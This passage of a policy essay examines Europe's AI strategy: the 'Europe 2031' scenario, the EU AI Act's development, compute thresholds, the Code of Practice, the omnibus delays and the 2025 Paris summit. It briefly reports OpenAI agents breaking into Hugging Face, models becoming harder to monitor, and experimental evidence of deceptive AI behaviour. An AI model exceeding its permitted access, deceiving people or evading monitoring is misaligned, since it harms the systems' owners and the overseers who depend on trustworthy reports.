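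The story then moves to 2027, when criminals use a freely available model to launch a wave of ransomware, which locks victims out of their computers until they pay. The worst-hit organisations are those that had switched to weaker European suppliers for the sake of sovereignty. In 2029 the United States runs short of computing power, rations access to its best models by country and halves the allocation for most of Europe. The leading American AI company buys up struggling European carmakers and toolmakers, unemployment and French debt rise, and the EU starts to break up. By 2031 Europe's only remaining leverage is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the whole AI industry needs. The United States demands control of ASML, and Europe must choose whether to become an American protectorate, side with China or decline alone.

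The authors make five recommendations:

1. Invest in energy, chips and data centres on a scale Europe has never attempted in peacetime, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to the best models.
2. Form a small coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also control parts of the AI supply chain.
3. Follow Denmark in making it easier for firms to change their workforce while the state supports and retrains people who lose their jobs.
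4. Build on Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI, since it probably can't compete in language models.
5. Offer voters a positive vision of AI, which the authors admit they haven't written.

The day after the story was published, Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models, a step the story places in 2029. But Washington cited national security, whereas in the story it is rationing scarce computing power, so the story was right about Europe's weakness but not about the cause. The later chapters depend on a long series of events, from the ransomware to the ultimatum over ASML. Each is believable, but all of them happening is much less likely than any one of them.

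Safety advocates did not welcome the scenario as support for their cause. At a conference on large-scale AI risks in Leuven in June, Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy and research, said that Europe shouldn't copy the American model of giant data centres and "huge, autonomous models", because of the consequences for safety. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, also reports the scenario's answer, given only in a list of frequently asked questions, that Europe can make AI safer worldwide only if it competes at the frontier. Both sides agree that AI may soon become extremely powerful, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether Europe should build more of it.

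Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, said that spending public funds on data centres in partnership with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security". Juijn replied that few European firms can build data centres on the necessary scale and that, in the worst case, Europe could cut the power to American ones on its soil. That might work as a threat, but carrying it out would shut down computers that European hospitals and companies had come to rely on.

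### Leaving the race

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron, a Belgian author and adviser on technology strategy, accepts that Europe can't keep up and asks why it should try. He wants the continent to stop racing to build the most powerful model and instead run a "marathon" to make the best use of AI in its economy and society. He agrees with *Europe 2031* about working with Canada and Japan. His main objection is that the paper's plan would deepen the dependence it warns about. American companies remain subject to American law wherever their machines are, so he thinks a guarantee of access would mean little because Washington could still switch the systems off.

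Caudron favours open-weight models for most of what companies and governments do with AI, such as translating a text, which he says doesn't need the newest model. He compares the best models to a Ferrari in Paris, a superb car but useless for improving the city's transport, which needs cargo bikes, small electric cars and good buses.

This is persuasive for translation but much less so for security. A translation tool doesn't have to keep ahead of a rival, but a hospital's defences have to keep up with whatever attackers are using, and in the story's ransomware chapter they don't. His plan also depends on other countries continuing to give good models away. CeSIA's July newsletter mentioned reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.

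Caudron calls it nonsense to fear that someone else will build AGI if we don't. He argues that no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the world order on which it also depends. That risk may deter a deliberate attack, but it doesn't prevent accidents. No government decided to use the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example. The United States could also make Europe poorer without attacking anyone, by keeping its best models for itself.

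## What the EU AI Act puts first, and why

Caudron wants Europe to care less about who builds the most powerful model and more about how people use AI. The EU AI Act began from a similar idea. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the rules for a system depended almost entirely on its purpose, so a program that sorted job applications faced far stricter rules than one that could write an essay. Lawmakers added rules for the most capable models later, after a fight with three of the EU's largest governments. By December 2026 these were in force, but much of the original core wasn't, because the Parliament and the Council had postponed it.

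### Four sets of rules

The Act has four main sets of rules, and most everyday software, such as a spam filter, falls outside all of them.

- It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work.
- It puts conditions on "high-risk" uses. Some are decisions that can change a person's life, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. Others involve safety in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Companies that make these systems have to manage the risks, check their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the results.
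- It requires openness about AI. Chatbots have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and publishers of deepfakes have to label them.
- It covers general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. Their makers have to document them and respect copyright. They have further duties if a model could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm of a kind that only the most capable models could cause.

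The size of the fines gives some idea of the Act's priorities. A company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice, but only up to 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk uses or general-purpose models.

### Why the Act began with uses

In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal, the Commission said its first objective was that AI sold and used in the EU should be safe and respect fundamental rights. It wanted to burden companies only when a system was "likely to pose high risks to fundamental rights and safety". The Commission also explained why it was proposing a law. Ursula von der Leyen had promised one on the "human and ethical implications" of AI before she took office in 2019. In October 2020 the Council's presidency had asked for action on opaque, biased and unpredictable systems, and the Parliament had passed resolutions on ethics, liability and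 copyright.

There was also a legal reason for this approach. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers laws that keep the single market working. The EU had long used that power to regulate machinery, toys and medical devices. Under such laws, legislators set broad safety requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and someone checks the product before it goes on sale. This works well for a program that reads X-rays, because an inspector knows what it is supposed to do, but badly for a language model, which can be used for tasks as different as drafting personal letters and screening job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models.

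The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release and nearly two years before the open letter calling for a pause. The public argument over imminent AGI hadn't started, so the proposal's priorities can't have been a reaction to it. It would therefore be wrong for critics of AGI forecasts to take credit for the Act's focus on discrimination and safety, or for AI safety advocates to blame them for it.

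The Commission's test did suit the critics, though. It wanted to regulate where there was good reason for concern, or where concern could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future". In 2021 hardly any official would have thought that loss of control over AI met that test. The Commission also promised ways to adapt the law as the technology changed, but within two years lawmakers were making much larger changes.

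### How general-purpose models got in

National ministers acted first, agreeing the Council's negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text already had a section on general-purpose AI. Officials had begun work on it before the release because they had noticed a gap in the proposal. A company could avoid most of the proposed duties by saying that its product had no particular purpose.

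The Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted to require makers of "foundation models", large models that other companies build products on, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. These were mostly present harms, even though the pause letter and the extinction statement had recently been in the news.

By autumn the Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, had settled on two tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), these rules included red-teaming a model before release (attacking it to find its weaknesses) and auditing it afterwards for bias and security problems. France, Germany and Italy then objected.

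In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models in place of the two tiers. Each developer would publish a model card, a document with details such as the model's size, intended use, limits and results in tests for bias. A new European body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. If companies repeatedly broke the code of conduct and didn't correct the problem, the EU could design penalties after studying what had gone wrong.

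Critics complained that this amounted to lofty principles with no outside check. That was a little unfair, given the proposed European body, but a regulator that can read a model card and not act on it is a weak check. In a letter to the German government on 28 November, AI experts warned that an Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure". Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carried a Reuters report, expected the paper to speed up the talks, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought the change of position could stop the whole law from passing.

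The three governments argued, without mentioning AGI, extinction or hype, that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", so the law should regulate applications. Emily Bender and her co-authors had made a similar argument in their reply to the pause letter. But Europe's digital-rights groups wanted binding rules for the models as well, for a good practical reason. If a thousand companies build hiring tools on one biased model, it makes more sense to check the model once than to inspect a thousand tools whose makers never saw the training data.

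Verfassungsblog attributes the three governments' position to pressure from the German AI company Aleph Alpha and from Mistral. Commercial interest is a better explanation than doubts about AGI, because the governments' paper is full of concern for European competitiveness. But governments can want a national AI industry without being lobbied, so company pressure probably wasn't the only cause.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and the negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023. France, Germany and Italy lost their main demand, since the deal set binding duties for the most capable models, with possible fines. They did get a code that companies could follow to show compliance.

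In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) describes how a coalition of governments led by France weakened the Parliament's attempt to ban most remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The final Act also exempts AI used for national security, which she argues lets governments carry out mass surveillance at protests and borders. This was a serious loss for digital-rights groups and others worried about present harms, but it happened because governments wanted the surveillance powers and had little to do with talk of extinction.

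### Where systemic risk begins

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Engineers usually estimate this figure for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and then by six.

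Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released that December, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

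This is about a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that its model beat the big Llama on most standard tests with less than a tenth of the computing. Both models are old now, and developers have kept finding ways to train capable models with less computing. The threshold counts only the computing used in training, not what a model uses afterward to work through a hard problem at length. Training computing was a decent guide to capability in 2023 but has become a worse one.

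The Commission can designate a model below the Act's compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. The threshold still matters a lot in practice, because crossing it triggers the duties automatically, whereas a designation requires officials to notice a model and justify their decision.

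Article 55 sets out four duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must:

1. evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

The Act mentions loss of control in *Recital 110*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain how to read the law but create no duties. The recital, on the European Commission's website, lists risks including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, discrimination and threats to privacy, but doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

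The EU had accepted loss of control as a subject for regulation by 2024, well before most of the incidents that made it front-page news. The relevant recital is cautiously worded and attributes the concern to unnamed "international approaches". But it shows that the law doesn't treat the danger as American science fiction, and that the tier for powerful models was written with other dangers in mind too.

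### The Code of Practice

A company told to assess and reduce a risk still needs to know how. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to draft a code of practice, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

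Yoshua Bengio, whose appointment Bareis and colleagues noted, chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. The position was influential, but he shared the work on the safety chapter with two other chairs. One was Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who is better known for criticising the power of technology companies than for predicting catastrophe.

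The safety chapter names four risks that companies must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The first draft, in November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination. In the final version, companies have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they can decide whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

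When officials and experts drafted the Code's list of systemic risks, they kept loss of control and removed discrimination. This is better evidence for the distraction argument than anything its supporters usually cite. The removal has a respectable legal defence, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models and covers far simpler programs, like the Dutch tax authority's, in its rules on high-risk uses. But this defence is reassuring only if those rules apply, and four months after the Code came out, the Commission proposed to postpone them.

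About two dozen companies signed the Code at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

The split doesn't fit a simple story about who benefits. Mistral accepted a code that lists loss of control as a risk, although its CEO, Arthur Mensch, dismisses most talk of extreme risks. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it too, which could mean that they take the risks seriously, or that signing changed little for them because they already had similar policies. The code doesn't require much sacrifice from any company that signs, since signatories mostly assess themselves.

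### Thirty-six people and a lot of questions

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. In August 2026 it gained the power to conduct evaluations and impose fines. It can also demand documents and take a model off the European market, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and it has to check the work of companies that employ thousands.

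On 24 August the AI Office sent its first questions to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

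These channels could matter because, as Brando Benifei complained, EU officials learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, describes those questions and an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups asked the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also said the EU needed to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

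People from both traditions of worry have advisory roles under the Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the scientific panel that advises on the Act. In November 2026, members of a separate advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of its two chairs. The forum's members have discussed working on AI companions and AI agents, which could interest either side.

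### What the omnibus delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's high-risk rules and its rules for general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused. It later changed its mind about the high-risk rules, but the rules for powerful models went ahead.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a proposal to simplify and delay parts of the Act. ("Omnibus" is Brussels jargon for one law that amends several others.) Industry lobbyists wanted more, including an explicit duty on regulators to encourage innovation. Earlier that year, Csernatoni had described a wider turn away from regulation, after a report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, blamed inconsistent and restrictive rules for part of Europe's economic weakness.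 The Commission had by then shelved a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before companies would have had to comply with the first high-risk rules. The table shows the dates that applied afterwards.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
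|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for marking the output of AI systems already on sale; otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
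| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new bans cover "nudifier" apps and more general systems if people can foreseeably use them to make the same kind of material and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The omnibus also made it easier for companies to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These changes strengthened protection against present harms.

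Other changes weakened the Act. Companies previously had to make sure their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support that knowledge. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope. A company that decides its system isn't high-risk after all must still register it, but no longer has to summarise why.

The delay will last longer than 16 months for some products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that a high-risk system already on sale before the new date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling the same version. If it launches a hiring program in October 2027, that version may never have to meet the Act's requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to meet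 them from the first day. Discrimination in hiring will remain illegal under other EU laws, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove if nobody has had to test the program or keep records.

### Did the frontier rules jump the queue?

The Act's rules on AI in hiring, credit, policing and benefits, which digital-rights groups cared about most, were drafted before the tier for powerful models but will apply more than two years after it. The critics have a real grievance about this delay, even though the bans and transparency duties went ahead.

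The reasons for the delay fit their explanation less well. The Parliament and the Council wrote that the technical standards were late, that national authorities weren't ready and that keeping the old date would raise costs. On the second point, a briefing from the Parliament's research service reported that only eight member states had named their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The high-risk rules needed dozens of standards and a working authority in each of 27 countries, while regulating general-purpose models required one office in Brussels and one code.

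Officials may have given the reasons that suited them. The AI Office also had to give companies guidance on the high-risk rules. That guidance came late, and the office had spent much of the previous year overseeing the Code. If it moved staff from the guidance to the Code, that would be the kind of institutional distraction the critics suspect, but nobody has shown that it did. Such a move also wouldn't explain why so many national governments had failed to name a contact point.

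The companies may have contributed to the delay. Csernatoni cites a 2025 analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. It found that a few large technology companies were dictating, behind closed doors, guidelines on how their own systems should respect fundamental rights. If that's right, companies that gained from the missing standards also strongly influenced how they were written. This suggests ordinary lobbying over costs rather than fear of superintelligence, though it doesn't prove that the companies stalled.

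Politics probably explains much of the rest. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers, hospitals and software firms in every EU country, and these organizations complain to their own governments. The strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on a few companies, most of them American, and few European voters would support a minister for giving OpenAI another year to comply. The rules aimed most directly at American labs are the ones that went ahead, which also counts against the idea that these labs used warnings of catastrophe to escape regulation in Europe.

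AI safety advocates' success is also weak evidence of what lawmakers consider most important. Lawmakers set the dates for the rules on powerful models in 2024, and keeping those dates required no new vote, so it doesn't show that they decided loss of control matters more than discrimination. The rules the advocates won are also weak in places. The high-risk rules require an outside assessment for some biometric systems, while the developer of a model that might help build a weapon can largely assess itself.

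The Commission has drafted a template that public bodies and some companies will have to use to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the assessments become mandatory in December 2027. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements, a deadline that predates the omnibus proposal. A scoring program like the Dutch one could run for years before it had to comply.

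## How the 2025 Paris summit moved away from safety

The AI Act binds companies by law, but governments outside the EU relied mainly on promises, many of which they collected at a series of international AI summits. Several promises made in Seoul in May 2024 were due at the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By then the French hosts had changed the meeting's purpose and thought it was time to leave "science fiction" behind. If talk of losing control over AI crowds out more urgent subjects, the Paris summit should have been the chance to discuss them.

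### What Seoul had promised for Paris

In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu, and each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, each company agreed to:

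1. assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. say what it would do if a model crossed one and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last item is strong language for a voluntary document. But the companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and nobody could penalise a company that ignored its thresholds.

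A day later, France, 26 other countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds of their own. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of model abilities that could pose severe risks: helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The governments had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for Paris. Shared thresholds would have been more useful than ones set separately by sixteen companies, because a company that sets its own threshold can change it when a competitor gets ahead.

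The governments also expected the next edition of a scientific report on advanced AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, to appear before the Paris summit.

### One theme in five

The change of emphasis began before Paris. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) points out that after Bletchley, South Korea dropped "safety" from the summit's title and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Seoul's promises on safety were still more specific than Bletchley's. France named its summit the AI Action Summit.

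The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, along with cybersecurity, disinformation, ethics and discrimination. The description of that theme mentions serious risks from "malicious use" but not from a model that evades human oversight, which France had accepted as a possible severe risk nine months earlier. The government did promise in the press kit that "no subject will be avoided" and that the summit would take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments.

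The hosts had a decent argument for a wider agenda. By their count, only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 took part in none. A country with no frontier lab may reasonably care more about jobs or whether AI works in its languages than about thresholds for frontier models. *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Bletchley had room for 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

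But the hosts could have made room for these subjects without dropping Seoul's unfinished business. Caroli writes that many of the companies had published the frameworks they promised, but none presented one at the summit. They used the stage to show new products instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who now chairs the AI Act's scientific panel, describes where the safety discussions went in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI. Groups that wanted to discuss company frameworks and new security threats hastily organised their own sessions in hotels around Paris. The scientific report, by then called the International AI Safety Report, had come out about a week before the summit, and it was discussed in a back room.

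The summit's statement did not include the governments' thresholds, so the companies did better on their Seoul promises than the governments that were meant to oversee them.

### What Anne Bouverot said

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, was one of the opening speakers. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that delegates were told in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, says that Bouverot dismissed existential risks as science fiction and that this set the tone.

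She was less definite at the opening ceremony. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of using AI. That sentence doesn't mention extinction, AGI or loss of control. She had used nearly the same phrase in her introduction to the press kit, when writing about wanting to "demystify" AI. There, "science fiction" could mean little more than the public's vague ideas about the technology.

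She had been much clearer in an interview shortly before the summit. The Paris agenda omitted the risk of an AI system escaping human control, and she defended the omission by saying, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She also said that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment". Her critics were right about her opinion, but they seem to have attributed to the speech what she had said in the interview.

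"No evidence" is a narrower claim than "impossible", but it was still too strong. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, objected that researchers already had experimental evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Such behaviour in a test is evidence about the risk, even though the model has not escaped. Seventeen months later, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

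The summit's slogan made the same contrast. Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a second commentary, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, published by RUSI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who gave the keynote address, later said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that governments should "lead with science, not science fiction". This is good advice, but about a hundred scientists had just finished a report on the research into AI's risks, and the hosts could have had them present it in the main hall.

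### The money

Most people remember the investment announcements from the main hall. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen followed with €200 billion for Europe, of which only €50 billion was public. Companies pledged the other €150 billion, to be spent over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

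Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Arthur Mensch of Mistral also called for faster progress, as Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports. Macron said that Europe would simplify its rules because it had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that he still defended some rules in his closing speech, arguing that people would refuse to use AI if they couldn't trust it.

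### A statement without London or Washington

The summit ended with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The Canadian Prime Minister's office published the text with a list of 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. All EU members signed, as did China, India and Japan. Six of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul thresholds are not on the list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

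Caroli's impression that AI safety had disappeared from the official documents was almost right. One paragraph says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praises Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety, and notes the voluntary commitments made there. It also promises further work on transparency and the integrity of information. There is nothing about thresholds, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

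A British spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Campos and Touzet, who work on AI safety, thought the refusal might show a willingness to defend what Bletchley had started. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought instead that Britain was siding strategically with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued to test models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the new name is consistent with both interpretations.

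According to Caroli, the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Their refusal had little to do with a shortage of safety measures. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told the summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He talked instead about opportunity, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and attacked the EU's privacy and content rules.

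Vance also argued that restrictions on AI would unfairly benefit the companies already ahead. Mensch and Yann LeCun had been making the same argument for more than a year, as part of a European complaint about American power. Vance used it in Paris to tell Europeans to regulate American companies less. Tasioulas and his colleagues argued that anyone so worried about dominant companies should also want strong competition law, and they doubted that the Trump administration did.

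### Scepticism, industry or American pressure

French officials were sceptical about extreme risks well before the summit. In July 2024, Pouget wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that France had already "deprioritized" them. He read the March 2024 report of the French AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, as largely dismissing the risks as hype and suggesting that they served to justify barriers against newcomers. For example, President Biden had ordered American cloud companies to report when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models, and the commission called this an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget added that the commission seemed unimpressed that Biden had also placed reporting duties on American AI companies.

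The organisers rejected predictions of disaster but kept the promises about AI that attract investors. The press kit calls AI "more than just an industrial and technological revolution", and Macron's introduction to it praises the technology's "immense potential". His government also celebrated €109 billion of investment that depended on the industry's claims, which it would hardly have done if it thought they were mostly sales talk. Critics such as James O'Sullivan and Alex Hanna would call both the predictions and the promises hype.

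Industrial ambition explains this combination much better. Rob Reich of Stanford attributed the turn away from safety to France's determination to prove that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies, the movement for open-source AI, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just released a cheap and very capable model. DeepSeek probably affected the mood in Paris, but its success came too late to shape the agenda, since the groups preparing the five themes had been meeting since the previous summer.

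Reich also thought that DeepSeek's success demolished the idea that safety advocacy is merely corporate protectionism, but that overstates what it showed. A cheap rival shows that the leading companies aren't secure, which gives them more reason to want protection. Supporting the idea would require evidence that particular rules would have kept rivals out, and DeepSeek's success doesn't show whether they would have.

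American pressure is the weakest explanation for the change of agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that Washington had insisted the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the same American objections. But the final statement refers to the UN several times and has a passage on energy and the environment. Only existential risk is absent, and it was already absent from the leaked draft dated 30 January, which Transformer published and which differs from the final text only in trivial edits.

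France moved away from safety on its own, and its position was visible in July 2024, before the American election. French officials may have left safety out of that draft to please Donald Trump, who had taken office ten days before its date, but they kept "diversity" and "inclusivity", words that Transformer's reporter saw at once could stop the Americans from signing. Pressure from Washington does help to explain why the summit ended without agreement.

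French scepticism about AI risk is hard to separate from French commercial ambition. If the risks are hype, the rules written to contain them only protect American companies, and France is free to build its own AI. Officials who wanted a French champion therefore had good reason to find the sceptics convincing. Before the summit, Pouget wrote that France would have to persuade other countries that it wasn't simply protecting its own companies. The summit was unlikely to persuade them, since by Transformer's account Mistral and other French start-ups got endless promotion there.

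### Present harms fared little better

Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that discussion of current harms, which required "no flights of fancy", was also "notably muted". If talk of runaway AI had been distracting people from present harms, less of it should have left more room to discuss them. He is a safety researcher and might be expected to find fault, but the summit's statement supports his observation. It endorses human rights and gender equality in general terms, but the words discrimination, bias, surveillance and privacy don't appear in it. The declaration from the Bletchley summit, which critics accused of being obsessed with doom, had a paragraph on fairness, bias and privacy.

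The critics did get some of what they wanted. Paris was the first of these summits to discuss AI's energy use. The signatories also said they wanted to avoid market concentration, and some launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. A separate initiative called ROOST, which Reich considered the summit's bright spot, offers free safety tools. But on energy and jobs, the statement mostly promises "observatories" to study the problem. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society wanted progress on both agendas. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and told Transformer that governments needed to do more about "systemic risks and group-based harms".

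According to Caroli, Macron described a European model for AI that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. He left out fundamental rights and safety, on which the Commission had based its policy since 2020. By 13 February the Commission had also shelved its AI liability directive, which American businesses had criticised, as Tasioulas and colleagues noted.

The organisers dropped extinction risk, the supposed distraction from present harms, but the space went mainly to investment. That is hard to describe as a victory for digital-rights groups, and it suggests that their main competitor for politicians' attention in 2025 was economic growth. One summit is weak evidence, though, because too many other things were changing at the same time, and present harms might have received even less attention if extinction had also been on the agenda.

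### Guillotined, and good riddance

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. His institute had urged countries not to sign the summit's statement. Stuart Russell called the statement's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because AI was advancing so quickly. Tasioulas and his colleagues also called it a "missed opportunity", but they welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats and regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

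Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued for the change in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He thinks politicians adopted the phrase "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. In his view, the phrase let them satisfy the "doomers" while they worked on real problems. He hoped Paris would "once and for all marginalize" existential risks, which he regards as a distraction.

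MacCarthy still wants institutes to test powerful models for bias and for the dangers he considers real, such as help with biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. By that standard, the Paris summit achieved little. Its statement mentions neither weapons nor cyberattacks, and his best example of progress, the renaming of the British institute, wasn't part of the summit. He also wished that Britain and the United States had signed the statement.

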